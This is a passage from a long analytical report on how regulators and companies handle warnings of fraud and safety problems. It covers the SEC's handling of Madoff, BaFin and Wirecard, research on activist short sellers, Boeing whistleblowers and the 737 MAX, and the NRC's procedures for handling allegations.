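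The unfinished checks themselves caused harm. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and that this persuaded more people to invest. If the SEC had ignored the complaints completely, Madoff would have had fewer clean examinations to cite.

### What the SEC changed

At the time of the Madoff scandal, the SEC was getting an estimated 700,000 tips and outside complaints a year, according to 6abc. That is about 2,700 every working day. Each regional office filed its tips where other offices couldn't see them, according to Ponzitracker's *SEC Unveils System Designed to Catch the Next Madoff*. This helps explain how two offices could examine Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until one of them learned of the other's examination from Madoff.

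Kotz's draft recommendations addressed most of the failures. He recommended that someone with experience of the subject review a tip before the SEC decides to drop it, and that staff conduct an in-depth interview with the sender if a complaint looks credible and compelling. He also wanted the SEC to record why it did or didn't act on each tip and who decided, and examiners to check a sample of the trades or balances with an independent third party whenever there is a specific allegation of fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) made 37 recommendations for examiners, including a 30-day limit for vetting tips.

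The SEC set up an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and analyze tips, which Compliance Week describes as the agency's first sophisticated system for doing so. In March 2011 it introduced a database of tips shared by all its offices. The database should prevent duplicate examinations, and it lets staff see when a hedge fund manager, an anonymous investor and a fraud analyst have all complained about the same firm. It doesn't ensure that examiners check a firm's records with the Depository Trust Company, so the rule about third-party checks is probably the most important change.

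### Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments and in 2018 joined the DAX, the index of Germany's leading listed companies. Journalists at the Financial Times had been questioning its accounts since 2015. On January 30, 2019, the newspaper reported that an executive in the company's Singapore office was suspected of using forged contracts. The story drew on internal documents from a whistleblower. Wirecard denied the report, and the share price fell steeply.

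On February 18, the German financial regulator, BaFin, banned investors for two months from making further bets on a fall in Wirecard's shares. It had never done this for a single company before.

BaFin's reasons for the ban looked respectable at the time. Critics who stood to profit from a fall in Wirecard's share price had attacked the company in 2008 and 2016, and the shares had dropped sharply both times. Bets against the company were growing again, and BaFin feared that another slide could damage confidence in the wider German market. Prosecutors in Munich had also passed on a tip about a planned attack on the company. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, supported the ban. BaFin didn't say that Wirecard's accounts were correct, and it asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body that checked listed companies'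 accounts, to examine some of Wirecard's.

In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several traders and two Financial Times journalists on suspicion of market manipulation. It suspected that traders had known about the articles in advance. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in 2020.

Traders might well have heard that an article was coming, but that had no bearing on whether somebody had forged contracts in Singapore. BaFin pursued the possible leak much harder than the alleged forgery. It was also suspicious of the short sellers' interests but not of Wirecard's, even though the tip about a planned attack came from Wirecard, which had more to gain from a ban on short selling than anyone. BaFin said the ban was meant to protect the market, but many investors took it as a sign that the regulator believed the company.

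In October 2019 the Financial Times published documents suggesting that Wirecard staff had inflated sales and profits in Dubai and Dublin. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't get the records it needed to verify a large part of the profits from 2016 to 2018. In June Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the company's latest accounts. Two banks in the Philippines that supposedly held the company's cash said Wirecard had no accounts with them. Commercial Payments International's *ESMA find loopholes in German supervision of Wirecard’s financial reporting* reports that €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

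As with Madoff, confirming the fraud at Wirecard required an inquiry to the institution that was supposed to hold the assets. A regulator could have asked for one in early 2019 while still investigating the traders.

The European Commission asked ESMA to examine what had gone wrong, and ESMA published its findings in *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). The review covers January 2015 to August 2020, according to ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case* (2020). The Paypers' *ESMA finds deficiencies in BaFin supervision of Wirecard's financial reporting* reports that the review found problems with BaFin's independence from companies and the government. ESMA also found that teams within BaFin had sometimes failed to share information efficiently. Strict confidentiality rules may have kept BaFin and the accounting panel from sharing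 information with each other, according to EU Reporter's *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020).

The investors' group BETTER FINANCE (2020) regretted that ESMA hadn't looked at how BaFin handled the newspaper's warnings. ESMA's review was about the enforcement of financial reporting, which partly explains the omission. But ESMA had also supported the ban in 2019, so it would not have been a neutral judge of it.

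### How short sellers make money

The investors BaFin wanted to stop were short sellers. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Someone who borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at €100 each receives €100,000. If the price falls to €60, buying them back costs €60,000, and the short seller keeps €40,000 minus fees. If the price rises to €150, the short seller loses €50,000, and the possible loss has no upper limit because a share price can keep rising.

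Most short sellers keep their reasons private, but activist short sellers publish theirs, usually in a report accusing the company of fraud or of hiding problems. They do this because they profit sooner if other investors believe the report and sell.

Short sellers don't always need to be right to make money. Suppose a report pushes a share price from €100 to €80 in a day. If the report is true, the price falls to €30 over the following year. If it is false, the price returns to €100 within a month. A short seller who sold at €100 and buys the shares back on the first day makes €20 a share either way. One who waits a year makes €70 a share if the report is true and nothing if it is false, and pays borrowing fees as well. Only the second short seller's profit depends on whether the report is true. A company or regulator that receives such a report should therefore ask whether the author still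 holds the short position and how long they intend to keep it.

### How often short sellers are right

*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) studies small investors who bet against US companies and then published their evidence. Shareholders sold in response, and prices fell even where other investors found it hard to sell short. The selling shows that people take such reports seriously, but not that the reports are accurate, since a frightening false report would also make people sell.

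A better test is what happens to the companies later. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to activist short sellers*, examined the allegations, the companies' responses and the outcomes. Brendel's university, CUHK Business School, says the consensus is that short sellers' analysis is usually accurate, especially since a false report could expose them to legal action. Its examples include Gotham City Research, whose 2014 report on accounting fraud at the Spanish Wi-Fi company Gowex led to the company's collapse. Like disasters, though, such cases are easy to remember, so they may not be typical.

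Companies rarely sue short sellers. Hedge Fund Alpha gives a count of 1,100 short sellers' reports on 906 companies, only 24 of which sued the publisher. By August 2025, the shares of all 24 had done worse than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since the report came out, and only four had risen at all. A lawsuit therefore doesn't seem to be a good sign that a company is innocent. But many ordinary companies' shares also lag the index, and a false accusation can do lasting damage, so these results can't show how many of the reports were true. They also don't cover the 882 companies that didn't sue.

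It is also hard to decide when to count a report as wrong. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that most fraud in large US companies goes undetected. If so, some unconfirmed accusations are probably true.

The strongest evidence of abuse comes from *Short and Distort* (2020), in which the law professor Joshua Mitts studied attacks on companies by pseudonymous authors. Share prices tended to fall after these articles and then recover sharply, and options trading was unusual around the time of publication. This is the pattern to expect if authors profit from a brief scare. Mitts also found signs that authors who had lost readers' trust started again under new names. Activist short sellers, who have an obvious interest in the matter, dispute Mitts's interpretation.

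Both sets of findings could be right, because they concern different people. Short sellers who publish under their real names can be sued and want readers to believe their next report, so they have much more to lose than authors with disposable pseudonyms. Publishing under a real name doesn't put a short seller beyond suspicion, however. The law-firm article *DOJ and SEC Crack Down on Market Manipulation* describes parallel cases by the US Department of Justice and the SEC against Andrew Left, one of the best-known activist short sellers. Prosecutors indicted Left for an alleged scheme to manipulate share prices, though an indictment doesn't prove guilt.

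False reports hurt the companies they target as well as the shareholders who sell in a panic. In a 2023 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Claire Liu, Angie Low and Talis Putnins argue that public campaigns by short sellers harm product innovation at the targeted companies. For a manager whose engineers have to spend months answering a false report, the setback to innovation is part of the damage.

American courts have been skeptical of short sellers' reports. A federal appeals court found one report unreliable because its author had a financial motive, used anonymous sources and disclaimed much responsibility for the contents, according to Mondaq (2025). The court also rejected the shareholders' argument that the company had conceded the allegations by not answering each one, because such a rule would be unworkable for companies that face anonymous accusations. That seems right for a lawsuit,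 in which shareholders seek money from the company based on the report, but a regulator needs much less evidence to decide whether to call a bank.

### Who exposes fraud, and whether to pay them

Short sellers are only some of the people who uncover fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how frauds at large US companies came to light. Investors, auditors and the SEC uncovered fewer than one would expect, given that finding fraud seems to be their job. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part. Many of these people come across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas a short seller has to look for it. Money seemed to motivate employees, who were more likely to come forward when the law offered them a share of what the government recovered.

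*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests an objection companies often raise, that rewards attract false claims. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Federal courts in some regions have interpreted the law more generously than in others, which let the researchers compare stronger incentives with weaker ones. Where incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, the government spent longer investigating them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted bad claims, that share should have fallen.

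The result is encouraging, although companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid a trial. It also comes from a system in which whistleblowers usually need a lawyer to take their case. Lawyers who get paid only if they win have good reason to turn down hopeless claims, so they filter claims before the government sees them.

The SEC had been paying informants long before Madoff confessed, but only for tips about insider trading. The law firm Finch McCranie quotes the inspector general's finding that the SEC had made very few payments in more than 20 years. In 2009 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, asked Congress for wider powers to pay whistleblowers. Markopolos (2009) also told the Senate that the SEC needed a whistleblower office and a reward program like those of the Justice Department and the tax authority. His proposal could benefit people like him, and Congress adopted much of it the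 next year. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

An informant under this program gets nothing unless the SEC wins, so the reward works like a short seller's bet that can't be closed early. But a mistaken informant usually loses only the time spent sending the tip, whereas a short seller may lose a fortune. PolicyRisk's *SEC Refines Online System for Reporting Financial Tips* (2025) puts that time at about 30 minutes for the online form, which people fill in around 35,000 times a year.

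## When a company investigates warnings about itself: Boeing

The SEC missed Madoff's fraud even though it had no reason to protect him. A company that investigates a warning about its own product has a reason to find nothing wrong, and in most industries it is also the first to investigate, because it has the drawings, the records and the people who understand them. Boeing is a well-documented example because Congress, regulators and accident investigators went through its files after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

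### Employees who act for the regulator

An airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA doesn't have enough specialists to check everything, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. These employees, whom Boeing called authorized representatives at the time, approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Other countries' regulators do something similar, because the people who know an aircraft best usually work for the company that builds it.

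The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

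A representative who finds that a design breaks a rule delays colleagues' work, and a manager who wants the aircraft certified may decide that representative's next raise. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed more than 520 members of the unit that did this work. Of the representatives who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion from having two roles.

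Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of the people surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure. Its chief engineer, John Hamilton, said that Boeing trained its managers on the subject and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. The survey measured what people felt, so it can't show that anyone approved something unsafe. But if nearly everyone knows how to report pressure and more than a third still feel it, more training on reporting it probably won't help much.

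The House committee also found several cases in which representatives had important safety information but didn't pass it on to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing, so those warnings reached only the company whose design they criticized.

### Four warnings

Four Boeing employees gave well-known warnings about the company's aircraft. The table shows how they began.

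| Who gave the warning | What it was about | How specific it was | Who received it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Pierson, senior manager, 2018 | The 737 factory | Described tired workers and skipped procedures, but no faulty part | The head of the 737 program |
| Curtis Ewbank, engineer, 2019 | A safety feature that Boeing rejected | Named the feature, the decisions and the reasons given | Boeing's internal ethics process |
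| John Barnett, quality manager, before 2017 | Parts and assembly of the 787 | Named types of parts and where the problems were | His managers |
| Sam Salehpour, quality engineer, public in 2024 | Gaps in the 787's fuselage | Gave measurements and failure rates | His managers |

In June 2018, Boeing was raising production at its factory in Renton, near Seattle, from 47 to 52 aircraft a month. Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside. He wrote that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established procedures and might be building hazards into the planes. He said he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane" and recommended stopping the line until workers caught up.

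Although the email named no faulty part, Boeing could have checked it by having inspectors from another site closely examine a few finished planes. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that Boeing was trying to give people time off. Pierson got a meeting only after five weeks and another email. He says he told Campbell that the military would stop work under such conditions, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Campbell later wrote that he was already taking action, but didn't say what. Pierson retired early that August.

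After the first crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, spoke to a company lawyer and sent every member of the board a four-page letter. He says no director replied. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had reviewed each stage of production, added quality checks and reported back to Pierson, who denies hearing anything. Muilenburg also confirmed that Boeing hadn't slowed production in response.

Pierson was right that the factory was struggling. The Seattle Times reported that it was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule in early September 2018, up from 26,600 a week earlier. But he didn't predict the crashes. Both resulted from the design of MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high, and in both crashes the sensor was wrong. Pierson hadn't worked on the design and didn't know about the flaw. The House committee found no evidence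 that the problems he described had contributed to either crash. This finding is fairly convincing because the committee's staff were so critical of Boeing.

The cause of the sensor failure on the second plane is still disputed. Ethiopian investigators later blamed electrical defects from production, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Even if the Ethiopian investigators are right, a safer design would have tolerated the failure of one sensor.

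While working on the MAX's cockpit systems, Curtis Ewbank argued for synthetic airspeed, a feature Boeing's 787 already had. An airliner normally calculates its speed from air pressure, which it measures with small tubes on the nose. Synthetic airspeed estimates the speed from other data, such as GPS and the angle at which the air meets the wing.

According to HeraldNet, Ewbank's 2019 ethics complaint alleged that managers had twice rejected the feature because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", and that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, then rejected it a third time for the same reasons. Boeing's documents support part of this. In 2013 a company pilot warned that making the feature standard would probably jeopardize Boeing's plan to let existing 737 pilots switch to the MAX without simulator training. A year later an internal engineering document recommended adding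 it to the 737 anyway. Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX program, told congressional staff that he hadn't heard of the proposal until the press reported it. He said Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because the function wasn't required.

Boeing told CNN (2019) that it doesn't comment on internal complaints. It did send Ewbank's complaint to the Justice Department, according to TravelPulse's *Engineer Claims Boeing Prioritized Cost Over Safety During 737 MAX Development*. The department was already conducting a criminal investigation into the MAX, so someone outside Boeing read the complaint, which doesn't happen with most internal complaints.

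In a 2020 letter to the Senate, Ewbank said he believed the feature might have prevented the crashes, HeraldNet reported, but nobody has shown that it would have. The House committee thought it might have given the first crew another clue that a sensor had failed. But the second crew crashed even though it had correctly diagnosed the problem.

John Barnett worked at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina until 2017. He said workers under pressure had taken defective parts from scrap bins and fitted them to aircraft, and that assembly left sharp metal shavings near flight-control wiring. He also said about a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems in one test had failed.

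In 2017 the FAA found that Boeing couldn't account for at least 53 defective parts, and ordered it to fix the problem. The FAA also told Boeing to clear the shavings from planes before delivering them. Boeing acknowledged that some oxygen bottles from a supplier didn't work properly, but said it had removed them before any reached an aircraft. It also said its engineers had reviewed Barnett's concerns and concluded that they didn't affect safety.

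The FAA confirmed that parts were missing, but nobody has proved publicly that workers fitted them to planes. The parts might have gone into the trash. Boeing didn't have the records that could have settled the question.

Barnett also accused Boeing of retaliating against him for his warnings. The Labor Department dismissed his complaint, and he was appealing when he died in March 2024. Police concluded that he had killed himself. His family sued Boeing and settled in 2025, so no court ruled on whether Boeing had retaliated.

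In April 2024, Sam Salehpour told a Senate subcommittee that Boeing had joined sections of the 787's fuselage without properly filling the gaps between them. Boeing's limit for an unfilled gap was 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a human hair. In the data he examined, workers had not dealt properly with 98.7% of the gaps above that limit. He believed this could make the structure wear out early, and he wanted airlines to check the whole fleet.

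Boeing called his claims about the 787's structure inaccurate. Its engineers said they had put a test airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times the number the plane is designed for, without finding fatigue. They said they had also found none in maintenance inspections of almost 700 planes.

Boeing had found oversized gaps itself several years earlier and had stopped most 787 deliveries for more than a year while dealing with these and other defects. So Salehpour was right that some gaps exceeded the limit. His claim that they endanger planes in service remains unproven, and Boeing's tests count against it. But those tests came from the company he accused, and a test airframe is a fair comparison only if its gaps were as large as the worst ones in service. An outside engineer could check that from the gap measurements.

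### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, covers an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

This failure did come from production. Workers had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it. Nobody had properly documented the work, so no quality inspector checked it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to do the job, and none of them was working when someone closed the plug.

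Investigators never found the bolts or learned who closed the plug. Even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident, Michigan Public (2025) reports. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had been ineffective, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reports.

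Pierson had warned about people bypassing procedures at the same factory, so the accident makes his description of the factory more believable. But the plane was built about five years after his email, so the missing bolts don't show that the planes he saw in 2018 had similar faults. His warning also gave no one a reason to look at door plugs in particular.

### Reports that leave no record

An expert panel that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes found that Boeing employees often report safety problems without leaving a proper record. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA published the panel's conclusions in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

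Boeing introduced an official reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019. But many employees didn't trust it to keep them anonymous, or didn't know which of the company's several reporting systems to use, and most preferred to raise concerns with their manager. The panel couldn't confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns raised this way. It also found that people who filed a formal report didn't consistently learn the outcome.

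Telling a manager is often sensible, since a good manager can fix a small problem in an afternoon. But if the manager is causing the problem or doesn't want to hear about it, a spoken warning is easily ignored or forgotten. The company also can't tell when five people have told five managers about the same fault.

Even a formal report could end up with the people it criticized. The panel learned that managers with power over pay, promotion and discipline might also investigate safety reports, including those from people who worked under them. Some employees hesitated to report for this reason. The panel recommended making investigations independent enough that employees could trust nobody would retaliate.

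Boeing had already made changes to protect the employees who act as the FAA's representatives. In 2021 it separated their administration from the design engineers, and in 2022 it gave them a neutral adviser for work-related concerns. The panel thought these changes reduced the opportunities for retaliation but didn't remove them. A representative's company supervisor could still influence their pay and took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

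Boeing told CNN that it had "taken important steps" but had more work to do, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

In spring 2024, Boeing said that employee reports had increased by more than 500% compared with 2023, and presented this as progress. It may have been, but the increase also followed a frightening accident and a company campaign urging people to speak up. Better measures would be how long people waited for an answer and the substantiation rate, which is the share of investigated reports that investigators found at least partly true. Boeing would also have to say who investigated the reports, because a biased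 investigator can lower the substantiation rate.

### Why a reasonable manager may dismiss too much

A manager doesn't have to be dishonest for this arrangement to go wrong. In the brake example, a false alarm cost the company 1 unit and a miss cost 9, so it should stop a shipment when the chance of danger is above 10%. Suppose the person deciding is a factory manager whose performance review depends on deliveries. The manager feels the full cost of a delay but only a tenth of the cost of a miss, because a fault may take years to appear and others will share the blame. For the manager, a miss costs 0.9, and the threshold becomes:

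1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 53%

The neutral engineer's warning, which meant a 30% chance of danger, would no longer stop the shipment. The manager would also have less reason to test the valve after the competitor's warning. At an 8% chance of danger, the manager loses about 0.07 on average by dismissing the warning and 0.1 by testing. For the company, the test is still clearly worthwhile.

The expert panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing's 2022 annual incentive award, though the company's real incentives are harder to measure. Executives have other reasons to care about safety, including their consciences and the enormous cost of a crash. Still, someone with a monthly delivery target is poorly placed to decide whether to stop the production line.

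Boeing did sometimes halt operations because of a warning. In May 2017, a supplier reported that some discs in the MAX's new engines might be defective. Boeing suspended MAX flights, sent about 30 engines back for inspection and delivered the first MAX less than a week later. The supplier had named a specific part and was admitting its own fault, which gave Boeing little reason to doubt its motives. Boeing also had only 21 of the aircraft at the time. Pierson named no part and asked Boeing to halt a production line that was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a month. The comparison suggests that Boeing could respond well to a specific warning when checking it cost little and the fault lay with someone else.

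Biased dismissals can also make later warnings look less credible. If managers investigate complaints about their own units and reject most of the true ones, the company's records will list few complaints as valid. The next manager can then cite those records as a reason to spend little time on a new complaint.

Failing to reply to a warning can also turn an employee into a public critic. Pierson began as a loyal manager writing privately to a superior. When he didn't get a satisfactory answer, he went to the chief executive, then the board, then federal agencies, and finally testified against Boeing at a public hearing. His message changed little over that time. An early meeting and a list of what Boeing had checked might have kept the discussion inside the company, where it would have been easier to get details from him.

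Retaliation affects people who never complain themselves. Ewbank wrote in his complaint that "the fear of retaliation is high, despite all official assurances". In 2021, Democratic Senate staff collected accounts from seven named aviation whistleblowers (Taddonio, 2021). The staff concluded that Boeing and its suppliers had put undue pressure on engineers acting for the FAA and retaliated against those engineers, according to HeraldNet's *Whistleblower report*.

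*Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) describes a more recent case that hasn't been decided. A former manager accuses Wisk Aero, which is developing pilotless air taxis, of cutting FAA-required software tests to meet a deadline. The manager reported this internally and alleges that Wisk fired them for it. Even if the court rejects the claim, colleagues who saw someone report a problem and then lose their job may hesitate to report problems themselves.

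### What independent reviewers change

It's hard to tell from Boeing's history alone how much independence matters, because outsiders usually arrived after an accident, when everyone was paying more attention. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) gives cleaner evidence from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In the experiment, a randomly chosen group of factories instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

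Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the real figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a favorable audit.

The experiment changed several things at once, including bonuses for accurate auditors in its second year, so the improvement may not have come from independence alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a factory is too rushed to build safe aircraft. But the old auditors were in a similar position to a Boeing manager investigating a complaint about the manager's own unit, and that position made their reports nearly useless.

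Outside review has had some clear effects at Boeing. The FAA's inspection confirmed Barnett's claim about missing parts. After the door plug accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and didn't allow an increase to 42 until October 2025. Pierson had asked for a pause in production in 2018 and didn't get one, but in 2024 the FAA could impose a limit without Boeing's agreement.

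Outside reviewers can also be slow or too close to the company. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview with Pierson, and did so only after members of Congress from both parties pressed for one. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. In those cases, the managers gave weight to Boeing's business interests.

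Penalties may be too small to change a manufacturer's incentives. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases, some of which concerned tools and debris left inside aircraft. Workers later found debris in the fuel tanks of dozens of undelivered MAX planes. In September 2026 the FAA told Reuters that Boeing had paid a further $3.1 million earlier that year (BNN Bloomberg, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026). *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that neither Boeing nor the FAA had announced the payment, which covered production and safety violations involving the 737. Moody's once estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX it sold, so the $3.1 million fine was about a quarter of the profit on one plane.

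One of those violations matched the warning in the 2016 survey. When the FAA proposed the fine in September 2025, it said a Boeing employee had pressed a company representative to sign off on a 737 MAX so Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The representative had already decided that the plane didn't meet the standards.

The FAA nevertheless restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual plane is safe to fly, on July 17, 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Does Boeing's (BA) FAA Win Signal the 737 MAX Turnaround*. A year earlier, Homendy had said that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but needed to do more (OPB, 2025). In November 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News'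 *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The auditors could repeat the 2016 survey and ask Boeing's representatives, without their managers present, whether they still feel undue pressure.

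## Intake rules that test the claim before the claimant

At Boeing, what happened to a warning depended a good deal on which manager heard it. Other organizations decide in advance who reads a warning, what they ask and how soon they must answer, so opinions of the sender have less influence. The table compares four such systems, all in use for at least two decades.

| System | What comes in | Who sorts it | What they ask | Time limit | What the sender hears |
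|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulator | About 260 allegations a year | A board of at least three officials | How much would this matter for safety, and how can we check it? | Board normally meets within 30 days | Acknowledgment, progress letters and findings |
| US aviation reporting system | More than 100,000 reports a year | Two analysts with aviation experience | Is there a hazard that somebody should know about now? | Five working days | Proof of submission, and sometimes a phone call |
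| Company hotlines | Mostly complaints about treatment at work | Managers or compliance staff | Is it true, and did anyone break a rule? | In the EU, three months for an answer | Varies by company and country |
| Intelligence grading | Reports from agents and other sources | Intelligence staff | How reliable is the source, and how believable is the content? | None | No set reply |

### Nuclear plants

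Warnings about nuclear plants in the United States go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets no threshold for accepting them. An allegation is any claim, not yet proven or disproven, that something is improper or inadequate in an activity the agency regulates. The sender can be a person or an organization, so a rival's letter is accepted on the same terms as an engineer's. Staff can also open a case based on a newspaper article or a social media post.

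The NRC employee who takes the call tries to get as much detail as possible and a way to reach the caller again. If a caller wants to stay anonymous but the number shows on the phone, the employee tells the caller and asks whether the NRC may use it to get more information. The employee then has five days to write up the allegation and send it to a coordinator, who enters it in a database.

Normally nobody checks the allegation or mentions it to the plant until a review board has met. The board includes a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other official. It considers how much each concern would matter for safety, decides who will check it and by when, and records its reasons. Its listed tasks don't include judging the sender's motives. If a danger might need immediate action, managers can act before the board meets.

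The rules also cover allegations of deliberate wrongdoing that are too vague to act on. The staff first try to get more detail from the sender. They can ask the agency's investigators to help with interviews, and they normally approach the plant only after that. This order makes sense because a plant can easily answer a vague question with a vague reassurance, and it also learns that somebody has complained.

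Within about 30 days, the NRC sends any sender who has given a name a letter restating the concerns, so that the sender can correct a misunderstanding before anyone spends months investigating the wrong thing. If the case stays open, the NRC writes again at least every 180 days. In the final letter, the staff explain what they found on each concern, and sometimes they conclude that the sender had the facts right but that they didn't amount to a safety problem. A sender who thinks the answer is wrong can say so, and the board then has to meet again. Ed Pierson said he never got such an answer from Boeing.

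According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, the agency's allegations staff also keep the sender's name from the inspectors who investigate the claim. This is a practical way to mask a name because the allegations staff can still contact the sender with questions. It can't work for an employee who says that a plant punished them for speaking up. That employee has to let the NRC name them, because nobody can investigate the punishment of an unknown person.

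### Asking the plant to check itself

The NRC often asks the plant to look into the allegation, which is the most disputed part of the program. The plant is mainly responsible for its own safety and can check quickly, but like Boeing, it has an interest in finding nothing.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the NRC's then policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to the plant. In a letter to the agency following a panel discussion in February 2009, POGO asked it to refer as few as it could.

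In 2007 the NRC received a letter saying that guards at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty. It passed the claim to the plant's owner, Exelon, which reported that it couldn't confirm it. Later that year a television station obtained a guard's video of his colleagues asleep. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010), an earlier edition of the rules, cites a review of the lessons from allegations about inattentive security officers.

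Under the current rules, the NRC generally doesn't ask the plant about an allegation when doing so would expose the sender or compromise an investigation. It also doesn't ask when the allegation is against senior managers or the people who would receive the request, because an independent review would be unlikely. When it does ask, it expects the plant to use qualified, independent reviewers and to justify how many people they interviewed and how many parts or records they sampled. NRC staff then have to verify some of the answer themselves.

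These conditions would have ruled out some of what happened at Boeing, where managers could investigate reports from people who worked under them. The last condition could be stricter. Staff can meet it by inspecting the plant, but also by confirming that a procedure mentioned in the plant's answer exists. A plant hiding sleeping guards could easily cite a real procedure against sleeping.

### What a substantiation rate can tell

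The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations, most of which contained one to three concerns. Over five years the agency substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other uses of radioactive material. The yearly figure for reactors ranged from 18% to 26%.

In the brake example, only 5% of the usual worries about a valve were about a real danger. If about 22% of reactor concerns prove at least partly true, an inspector has good reason to take each one seriously. But that figure isn't the chance that a nuclear worker's warning is about a real danger, because many of these concerns aren't about equipment. The three largest groups in 2024 were discrimination against people who had raised safety issues, deliberate rule violations, and working conditions that discouraged people from speaking up.

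The figures also combine reports from very different senders. Companies reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, often after starting to investigate their own staff. A company that reports its own employee has probably looked at the evidence already and has little to gain by making the story up.

A low substantiation rate doesn't mean that people are lying. By the end of April 2025, the NRC hadn't substantiated any of the discrimination concerns from 2024, but most of those that called for an investigation were still open. Of the closed cases that had passed a first legal test, 83% ended because the sender withdrew the complaint after the NRC had offered mediation or an investigation, so nobody will learn from them whether the complaint was true.

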